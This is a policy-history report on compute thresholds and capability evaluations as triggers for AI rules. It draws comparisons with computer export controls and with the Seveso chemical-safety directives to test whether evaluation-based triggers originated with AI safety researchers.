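# Compute thresholds and capability evaluations as triggers for AI rules, and which policy traditions produced them

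## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Rules about severe risks from artificial intelligence are meant to cover the few models that might cause a catastrophe, and not others such as spam filters and chess engines. The people who draft these rules pick out those models with a trigger, which is a condition in a rule or commitment that brings a duty into force once a model, a firm or a site meets it.

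A trigger can be based on the amount of computing used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers a general-purpose model only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Applying this threshold doesn't require knowing what the model can do. A trigger can also be based on a model's capabilities. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump told US security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" under a voluntary scheme. A model that did well enough on the test would qualify regardless of its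 size.

The historical claim is that officials trained in export control and industrial safety would have written only thresholds on inputs such as computing power, and that triggers based on testing were the distinctive contribution of AI safety researchers. "AI safety researchers" here means the people and organisations, inside and outside AI companies, who worked on severe risks from advanced AI before governments regulated those risks. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a test or a trigger, so this section defines those terms first.

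### Inputs, ratings and tests

An input metric measures what goes into an activity. Examples are training compute, the money a company spends, and the tonnes of a chemical a factory holds.

Rated performance is what a machine should be able to do, calculated from its specifications rather than measured in a test. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a threshold for rated performance alongside its better-known threshold for training. It required owners of large computing clusters to report any with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second. An owner can calculate this capacity from the number of chips and the manufacturer's data sheet.

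Training compute and rated performance are easy to confuse because both are counted in operations, but the first is a total and the second is a rate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. If it runs at that rate for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, the rating is the car's advertised top speed.

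A capability evaluation is more like a driving test. Someone runs an AI model and marks its answers to find out what it can do, here mainly at tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. Rated performance falls between a capability evaluation and an input metric, because it describes what a machine can do without anyone testing the machine. This report gives it a separate name because historians who class it as a capability measure will find forerunners of AI evaluations where they would otherwise see only counting.

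Risk thresholds limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. To apply those figures, engineers have to analyse how the plant could fail, because the weight of the fuel isn't enough to determine the risk. Nuclear safety is part of industrial safety, so at least some officials in that tradition already worked with thresholds that depend on an assessment.

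### What a trigger does

Triggers also differ in the job they do. An entry trigger decides which models or firms a rule covers at all. An escalation trigger adds stricter duties for a model or site that the rule already covers. An evaluation duty is an obligation to test a covered model, whether or not the result changes what the developer must do next. It is easily mistaken for a trigger, and an invented rule shows why it need not be one:

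> A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model shall test whether the model can help a person without biology training produce a dangerous virus, and send the results to the ministry.

The compute figure is the entry trigger, and it leads to an evaluation duty. Suppose that one developer's model completes 2 per cent of the test tasks and another's completes 90 per cent. Both developers send in their results, and both may release their models the next morning. A newspaper could fairly report that the rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities, but no duty in it depends on how the tests come out. Now add one sentence:

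> If the model completes more than half of the test tasks, the developer shall not release it until the ministry approves the developer's safeguards.

The test result is now an escalation trigger, so the weaker model is released as before but the stronger one is delayed. The role of the initial compute threshold hasn't changed.

Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this design, with compute as an "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve scrutiny and capability tests to help decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They also point out that regulators in other fields make an easy measurement before looking more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic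 risks it creates.

AI companies adopted capability thresholds before regulators did. An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. A frontier safety policy is a document a developer publishes to set out its capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches one. Koessler and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published such a policy by mid-2024, and that regulators had not yet used capability thresholds.

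Real legal texts are less clear-cut than the invented rule. Heim and Koessler argue that even a bare duty to report test results pushes companies to take precautions, because they do not want to look irresponsible to the regulator. A legislature can also order developers to reduce whatever risks their tests reveal, without naming a result that counts as too dangerous. California requires large developers to publish how they define the thresholds for deciding whether a model is capable of causing catastrophic risks (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), which leaves the companies to write the thresholds themselves. The term "escalation trigger" would stop being useful if it covered all of these, so the strict test is whether the text ties a stated duty to a stated result.

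### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication on numbers that can have a fractional part. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model learns from).

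*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then runs backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

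Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives it 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 and Biden's order set one at 10^26, so the same model, with the same abilities, is at nearly four times the European threshold and 38 per cent of the American one.

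The formula leaves out some operations, chiefly those that grow with the length of the passages the model reads. When Erben and colleagues compared it with a more detailed calculation for Llama, the latter gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of about 6 per cent. One can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak rate of each chip, and the share of that peak they achieved. Llama's training used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which peak at close to 10^15 operations per second each. If they achieved 40 per cent of that, the run would have taken a little over two months. The cluster's combined peak was about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a sixth of the reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order.

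The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* let developers use either method, with an error of up to 30 per cent. Llama's estimate could therefore range from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network, N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the formula this way and still calls it the standard approximation. A model with 400 billion parameters that activates 40 billion of them per token therefore has a tenth of the training compute that its full size would suggest.

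It is harder to decide which operations count as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. California's legislators also count the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. The Commission counts all of these, plus the computing a developer uses to generate private synthetic data for the model, including samples it discards, but not the computing used for testing. Two officials who set the same threshold may therefore be measuring somewhat different things.

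### The claim as four premises

In these terms, the claim about officials and researchers comes apart into four premises:

1. The older regimes trigger on quantities. Export controls and industrial safety rules bring duties into force when someone counts or calculates an amount, and not when a test shows what a thing can do.
2. AI rule-makers would have followed those regimes if AI safety researchers had not been there to advise them otherwise.
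3. Evaluation-based triggers appear in AI rules.
4. No source but AI safety researchers would have supplied them.

The claim needs all four premises, and they are open to different objections. The premise about older regimes rests on a reading of old rules, and it is weakened if those rules contain triggers that depend on tests. It depends largely on how rated performance is classified. A defender must argue that a calculated speed is a quantity like any other, while a critic can reply that it was the closest thing to a measure of capability that officials could get for a computer.

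The claim that AI rule-makers would have copied the older regimes, export control and industrial safety, is a counterfactual about what would have happened if AI safety researchers had not contributed. It could be false even if those regimes contain only quantities, because officials could have borrowed from other traditions. Medicines regulators, for example, have long made permission to sell a drug depend on trial results.

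The premise that AI rules contain evaluation-based triggers is the easiest one to get wrong, even though it looks simple to check. A duty to evaluate is not enough to establish it. If a government adopted the invented rule above without its second sentence, the law would require testing but would contain no evaluation-based trigger whose origin needed explaining. The answer also depends on whether one looks at binding law, a voluntary government scheme or a company's own policy.

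The last premise is the hardest to defend, because it requires that no other group would have turned a test result into a legal condition. Security agencies test software and weapons, engineers at AI companies tested their models for commercial reasons, and academics had built benchmarks for years before anyone proposed using them in regulation.

The claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, evaluation-based triggers would never have entered AI rules without AI safety researchers. In the weak version, they would have come later or in another form, perhaps as a duty to test with no set consequence, or as a secret government test of one narrow skill. One clear case of officials arriving at such a trigger independently would disprove the strong version. The weak version could still hold, since the officials might have taken five years longer. It is also harder to test, because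 almost any difference in date or wording can be counted as support, so its defenders should specify how much later the triggers would have come or how they would have differed.

### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence is indirect because no one can rerun the history of AI regulation without the researchers. Precedents in older regimes are the most solid kind, because the texts are public and the dates are undisputed. They show which regulatory approaches were available to officials, but not which one officials would have chosen for language models.

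There is also traceable influence on a text. A drafter may have come from a research organisation, a phrase from a consultation response may appear in the final law, or a statute may adopt the structure of a company's policy. Such traces can establish that researchers supplied an idea, but they provide little evidence about whether somebody else would have supplied it a year later.

Jurisdictions where AI safety researchers had little part in drafting the rules come closer to an experiment. Finding evaluation-based triggers in those rules would be evidence against the claim, while finding only compute thresholds would support it. But drafters read one another's laws, which weakens the test. By the time most countries wrote AI rules, their drafters could copy from the American and European texts and from the companies' safety policies.

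The remaining kind of evidence is later adoption by officials from other traditions. When people from intelligence or cyber defence choose a test result as their trigger, as Trump's 2026 order has them do, their choice shows that the idea appeals well beyond the researchers who promoted it. But they chose it after those researchers had published on the subject for years, so their choice is weak evidence that they would have thought of it on their own.

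## Export controls on computers, chips and software

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. American officials have applied such controls to computers since the early Cold War, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design a warhead. If the first premise is right that people trained in this work think only in quantities, the computer rules should reflect that habit.

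### The supercomputer limit

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the US Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts that until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a communist country required the Commerce Department's approval. For decades, officials therefore hardly needed a numerical threshold. When the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer sales, they used a list of about ten named machines. Manufacturers came to find the licensing decisions arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a published definition of a supercomputer, set at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. By 1991 the two governments had replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

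MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. It was the unit of composite theoretical performance, a formula that CoCom, the Western allies' committee on trade with the Soviet bloc, adopted in 1990. For a single processor the formula was, in outline:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

Here TP is the theoretical performance, R is the processor's peak rate in millions of operations per second, and WL is the word length, the number of bits in each number it works on. A 64-bit processor's rate counted in full, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, and a 32-bit processor's rate counted at two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the exporter counted the fastest in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. A machine with four 64-bit processors, each with a peak rate of 500 million operations per second, therefore came to 500 + 3 × 375 = 1,625 MTOPS. An engineer could calculate this without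 running the machine, so composite theoretical performance is a form of rated performance.

With 1,625 MTOPS, that machine would have counted as a supercomputer in 1994. Two years later it would have been well under the limit for a civilian buyer in Moscow. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the increases:

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What the limit applied to |
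|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
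| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eleven years. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to derive the limit from evidence. They reduced the policy to three assumptions: some important military problems need very fast computers, some hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can keep the computers from those countries. If any of these is false, a limit serves no purpose.

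They used the last assumption to set a floor at the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control. Any buyer can get a small machine that many firms sell in large numbers through many dealers. They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

To set the ceiling, the authors asked people who worked on the military problems for the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up that computer's rating. The answer often depended on how quickly the job had to be done. A computer that takes a week to find a key is of little use to a codebreaker who needs it within 24 hours. One group of research and design tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including the defence of ships against cruise missiles, began at about 10,000. A government that set its limit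 above those levels would stop controlling the computers those tasks required.

President Bill Clinton's administration used both figures, setting a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in China and Russia and 10,000 MTOPS for a group of countries it was less worried about. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry, *Building on the Basics* (1995) provided much of the basis for the changes Clinton announced that October.

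A rating triggered the export controls, but officials justified it in terms of capability. They began with the tasks an adversary might carry out and worked back to a figure that an exporter could calculate. No licence depended on anyone attempting those tasks. This is close to the reasoning behind compute thresholds for AI, where the figure also stands in for abilities that are harder to observe.

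The proxy was also rough, as Goodman and colleagues admitted. Some military systems depended on how quickly computers could exchange data, which MTOPS barely reflected. Good data linking tasks to machines often didn't exist. They suspected that most military applications were already possible on computers whose export nobody could control, or would be by 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the much-cited example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray with 958 MTOPS, below the 1994 limit.

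### What the auditors found, and the test nobody adopted

By 2000 the ceiling played little part in setting the limit. *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the White House set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer with slightly lower performance, 26,000 MTOPS, widely by early 2001. The law also required the president to address every militarily significant use of computers up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 such uses, but the president's report covered 22. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the January 2002 increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, again focused on availability. The new limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors.

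GAO's auditors made the more basic complaint that the control applied to one machine at a time. A buyer could link many small computers into a cluster, and engineers had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could get. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

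No one had established what particular countries could do with the machines, either. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked the US national security agencies which countries could use such computers productively, and for which tasks, but received few answers (*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, 1998).

Officials considered replacing the rating with a test. In May 2000 a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department looked at Linpack, a standard benchmark that times a computer as it solves a large system of equations. The committee noted that the result changes with the operating system, which the exporter may not know, and recommended further study. Industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on a benchmark, and that once the government chose one, designers would find ways around it. Other experts proposed requiring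 a licence for any computer fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 most powerful, which ranks machines by a benchmark. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox had recommended a law to require testing of computers that foreign buyers might link into clusters.

None of these ideas became the licensing threshold, but they are still relevant to the historical claim. People in export control thought of test-based controls on their own in 1999 and 2000, and had practical reasons for not adopting them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that their training kept them from imagining such controls.

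### Adjusted peak performance

When the change came, it was to another rating. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, replaced composite theoretical performance with adjusted peak performance. It was carrying out a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom. The new formula was simpler:

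APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Each R is the peak rate at which one processor adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more. Each W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates adjusted peak performance for real machines. An AMD Opteron processor performs two operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by its weight of 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 of these processors comes to about 1.6 weighted teraflops, and a Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors comes to 16.6.

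Clusters remained a problem because, if ordinary networking equipment connects the computers, the exporter counts only the fastest one. A cluster of four-processor Opteron machines therefore has a rating of 0.00624 weighted teraflops whether it contains two machines or two thousand. The bureau had in effect conceded GAO's point and aimed the control at specialised supercomputers, which a determined buyer could not assemble from off-the-shelf parts.

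The bureau's guide explains that officials preferred a rating because they needed a measure that exporters could calculate easily, that the government could audit, and that didn't depend on which software the buyer ran. The bureau also considered it an advantage that nobody had to run a benchmark. Measurement still helped shape the formula, because the weight for vector processors came from observing how much of their peak speed they achieved on relevant applications.

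### The chip rules

Adjusted peak performance gives no credit for calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That suited simulations of nuclear explosions. Developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit numbers or shorter ones, so a chip could be excellent for AI and score poorly. When the bureau restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, it needed a different formula, which it later named total processing performance (TPP):

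TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, which was 4,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision.

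Under the 2022 rule, a chip that met the performance threshold needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This speed matters when thousands of chips train one model. The A100 reached exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which also scored 4,992 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

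In October 2023 the bureau removed the condition on data exchange, which brought the A800 under control. It also added a limit on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the rule with several smaller chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so none of the limits covered it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. Industry representatives had warned in 2000 that designers would work around a benchmark, and Nvidia's engineers were able to do the same with a rating.

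The chip rules gained a testing requirement in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is within both limits. The exporter must also commit to having an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves. The laboratory checks that the chips match the specifications in the application, but does not examine what an AI developer could build with them.

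### Model weights and rented computing

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security briefly extended export controls to AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the control applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Unlike MTOPS or TPP, this threshold was an input metric, because it measured the computation used to train a model.

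Of all these controls, this one fits the claim best. Export officials were regulating AI models directly, and they set a compute threshold with no test of what a model could do. But Biden's 2023 order had already used the same figure, 10^26, for its reporting requirement, and the bureau had proposed detailed reporting rules at that figure in 2024. The officials may have preferred to measure inputs, or they may only have reused a number the government had already adopted.

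The control was barely in effect before the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The bureau formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule that removed it dealt with a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's chips can rent time on them in another country. The bureau had seen the problem by October 2023, when it invited comments on the risks of rented computing, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China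 or certain other countries.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s at roughly 15,800 each. Operators have to add together the chips in data centres that share work as a single system, so the bureau has now dealt with the kind of aggregation that made MTOPS ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is relevant to the role of professional habit, because officials from outside the licensing office wrote the rule and they too used the TPP rating.

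### Range, function and use

Other parts of export control depend much less on counting. Since 1987 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have applied their strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The payload was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range was enough to matter in a regional war. This limit is based on what a weapon can do, but officials can apply it without a launch. Under the regime's technical notes, they calculate the maximum range from the design, assuming full tanks, the best trajectory and no wind. The missile limit is therefore also a measure of rated performance, although it is much closer than MTOPS to the harm that officials feared.

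Some software controls have no numerical threshold. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control tools for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", which they defined as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control applies to a product based on its purpose and functions. When the Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security researchers protested that it would cover the tools they used to find and report flaws. The Wassenaar countries narrowed the text in 2017, and the American rule did not take effect until 2022.

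An even closer precedent for AI dates from January 2020, when the bureau imposed a temporary control, later renewed, on software for analysing satellite imagery. The entry covered programs for training a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, to find objects in images taken from above. To be covered, a program had to let a user mark examples of an object such as a vehicle or a house, adjust those examples for size, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and then use the network to find more. Export-control officials had written a rule for AI software based on what the software does, without counting operations. They set no level of accuracy, however, so the rule applied equally to programs that found most objects and programs that missed most of them.

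End-use controls depend on the buyer's plans. Under the American "catch-all" rules, an exporter needs a licence for goods that appear on no control list if it knows they will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 2003 the government began to require licences for general-purpose microprocessors going to military users in China and Russia, while civilian buyers could import the same chips freely. The November 2026 rule depends both on what the exporter knows and on the 12 million TPP rating.

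Export controls have long depended on an item's function and intended use, which require no count, as well as on quantities. Export officials rely less on tests of what an item can do when they control computers and software, but they use such tests to decide whether some machine tools need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear-related exports, controls certain lathes if they can position a part to within six thousandths of a millimetre, as measured under the international standard ISO 230-2. A manufacturer can test each machine or use the average from five machines of the same model.

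A defender of the claim can answer that measuring a lathe is very different from finding out whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. The lathe does one thing, engineers agree on how to measure it, and the result doesn't depend on how cleverly the tester words a question. The distinction is fair, but it leaves a much narrower claim, that export officials had not made a licence depend on how well a piece of software performs a task. The satellite-imagery control supports this narrower claim, since researchers already had standard accuracy scores for finding objects in images and the bureau did not use one.

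## Chemical plant and chemical safety rules

Rules for chemical plants seem to fit the first premise better than export controls do. The EU's main law on chemical accidents applies to a site once it holds a set tonnage of a dangerous substance, which an operator can usually check from the stock records. But officials also had to decide which substances were dangerous, where to set the limits, and what a site over the limit should do, and they relied on tests and assessments for much of that.

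### Why British advisers counted tonnes

In June 1974 a pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, eastern England, and released tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The vapour exploded, killing 28 people and damaging 1,821 houses, shops and factories. Williams (1992), in *Major Hazards*, blames a badly designed modification to the plant. Two years later a runaway reaction at a factory in Seveso, near Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely poisonous compound. The cloud contaminated almost 2,000 hectares, and more than 70,000 animals died.

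The quantity of chemicals stored on site explains only part of what happened at Flixborough and Seveso. The large stock at Flixborough made the explosion worse but didn't cause it. The dioxin at Seveso wasn't part of the stock. Wilson's *Flixborough Versus Seveso* describes it as a very minor by-product of the normal process, which a side reaction produced in quantity when something went wrong.

After Flixborough, British officials set up the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. The employment secretary, Michael Foot, told Parliament that its proposed task was to identify installations that could endanger workers, the public or the environment, and to advise on controls suited to the hazard (Hansard, 1974). Finding these installations was a problem. A 1972 circular had told local planners to consult factory inspectors about sites with large stocks of certain chemicals, but *Quantification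 as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (Marshall, 1982) points out that it didn't tell planners how to discover which sites held such stocks.

The committee proposed a list of substances with a threshold quantity for each. Any operator holding more than the threshold would have to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Operators could apply this test without a risk analysis, and inspectors didn't need to know beforehand that a site existed.

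A limit also kept the number of sites manageable. Marshall argued that treating every chemical works as a major hazard would waste resources that the most dangerous ones needed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) similarly argued that regulators could not monitor anything if they received too many notifications. The Commission accepted that the risk of an accident also depends on the technology and the location, but it used the type and quantity of substance to select the sites that needed systematic checks and left the other factors to those checks.

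Wilson derived such a quantity for each chemical by asking how much of it could endanger one square kilometre if it escaped. For chlorine, he assumed a punctured tank and average weather, calculated how far the gas would drift before it became reasonably safe to breathe, and arrived at 10 tonnes. For ammonia, which is much less poisonous, the figure was 100 tonnes. The draft British regulations had the same two figures. Goodman and colleagues later reasoned in a similar way about their ceiling for computer exports.

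Nobody involved thought the number measured the risk at a particular plant. Wilson said that companies safely handled far larger amounts, that much smaller amounts could cause a major accident in the wrong circumstances, and that a detailed hazard study was still necessary. The committee planned to require such a study at ten times the notification quantity (100 tonnes for chlorine). The operator would have to survey the plant's hazards and send the results to the HSE. Barrell's *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations* lists questions that a survey should answer, including whether the company had found every possible cause of a runaway reaction and whether its staff were qualified enough.

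By the end of 1984 about 1,750 British installations had notified the HSE, according to Barrell's *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*. New regulations were about to require the 250 sites with the largest stocks to write a "safety case", a document showing that the operator had identified the possible major accidents and controlled them. About 1,000 others, with smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials, would also have to write one. Barrell, who worked for the HSE, doubted that those 1,000 reports would be worth the effort, and admitted that 24 tonnes of butane is hardly less dangerous than 26.

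### The two tiers of Seveso III

The 1984 regulations carried out the first Seveso Directive, which European governments had agreed in 1982. The current version, Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It gives most substances two limits. A site that reaches the lower limit is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the higher limit is an upper-tier establishment.

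Every operator in either tier must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, notify the authorities of what the site holds, and write and carry out an accident prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also prepare an internal emergency plan and produce a safety report that analyses how accidents could happen and shows that the precautions are adequate. According to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on an appraisal of the hazards.

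A company could try to stay outside the directive by keeping a little less than the limit of several different chemicals. The summation rule deals with this. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its limit and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Each q is the amount on site and each Q is the limit for that substance. If the total is 1 or more, the directive applies. Operators calculate separate totals for health, fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, so that a poison isn't added to a fuel.

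Take a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. The lower-tier limits are 10 tonnes and 50 tonnes, so neither chemical is enough by itself. Both are toxic to breathe, however, and belong in the same sum:

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The site is therefore covered. To see whether it belongs in the upper tier, the operator repeats the sum with the higher limits, 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 for ammonia. That gives 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, so only the lower-tier duties apply.

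Both the entry trigger and the main escalation trigger are therefore quantities. The safety report is an evaluation duty, but an operator doesn't move up a tier because the report finds a serious hazard. However, national authorities must prohibit the use of a plant if the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are "seriously deficient", which is a judgement about how well the site controls its hazards rather than how much it holds.

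### How tests change the limits

The first Seveso Directive relied mainly on a list of about 180 named substances. A list is clear, but a new hazardous substance is outside the law until someone adds it. In 1996 the second directive switched to defining coverage mainly by hazard class. Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, counts about 8,500 sites under this system and warns that even a slight change in the definition of a class can alter which of them the law covers.

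Under Seveso III, the result of a laboratory test can decide whether a company has any duties for a given quantity of a chemical. Suppose a company makes a new liquid pesticide ingredient and keeps 10 tonnes of it at one site. Toxicologists estimate the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If that dose is 4 milligrams by mouth, the ingredient is in the most toxic category, which has limits of 5 and 20 tonnes, so the site is in the lower tier. If the dose is 30 milligrams, and no other test gives a worse result, the ingredient is in the next category, which has limits of 50 and 200 tonnes, and the directive doesn't apply to the site.

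Seveso III has several entries for ammonium nitrate, and the limits depend partly on a detonation test. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can explode if contaminated or badly stored, as it did in Toulouse in 2001, killing about 30 people. Ordinary fertiliser-grade material that passes the test has a lower-tier limit of 1,250 tonnes and an upper-tier limit of 5,000 tonnes. Testers pack a sample into a steel tube, set off an explosive charge against it and measure how far the blast crushes the lead cylinders underneath. Fertiliser that fails has limits of 10 and 50 tonnes. A warehouse with 100 tonnes is therefore either outside the directive or in its upper tier, depending on the test result.

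This directly tests whether something can cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and a specified result changes the duties. It is closer to a capability evaluation than anything in the computer export rules, and European officials adopted it in 2003, long before anyone drafted rules for advanced AI.

Officials also adjusted some limits after looking at how chemicals behave outside the laboratory, according to Smeder's *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*, a report from the Commission's research centre. Chlorine's class would have given it limits of 50 and 200 tonnes, but officials kept them at 10 and 25 because chlorine had been involved in 11 per cent of the accidents in the EU's database. Bromine is in a more toxic class than chlorine, but experts thought it less likely to cause a major accident and gave it higher limits of 20 and 100 tonnes. Officials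 also raised the limit for one group of arsenic compounds, but they did so because the old limit would have covered too many sites.

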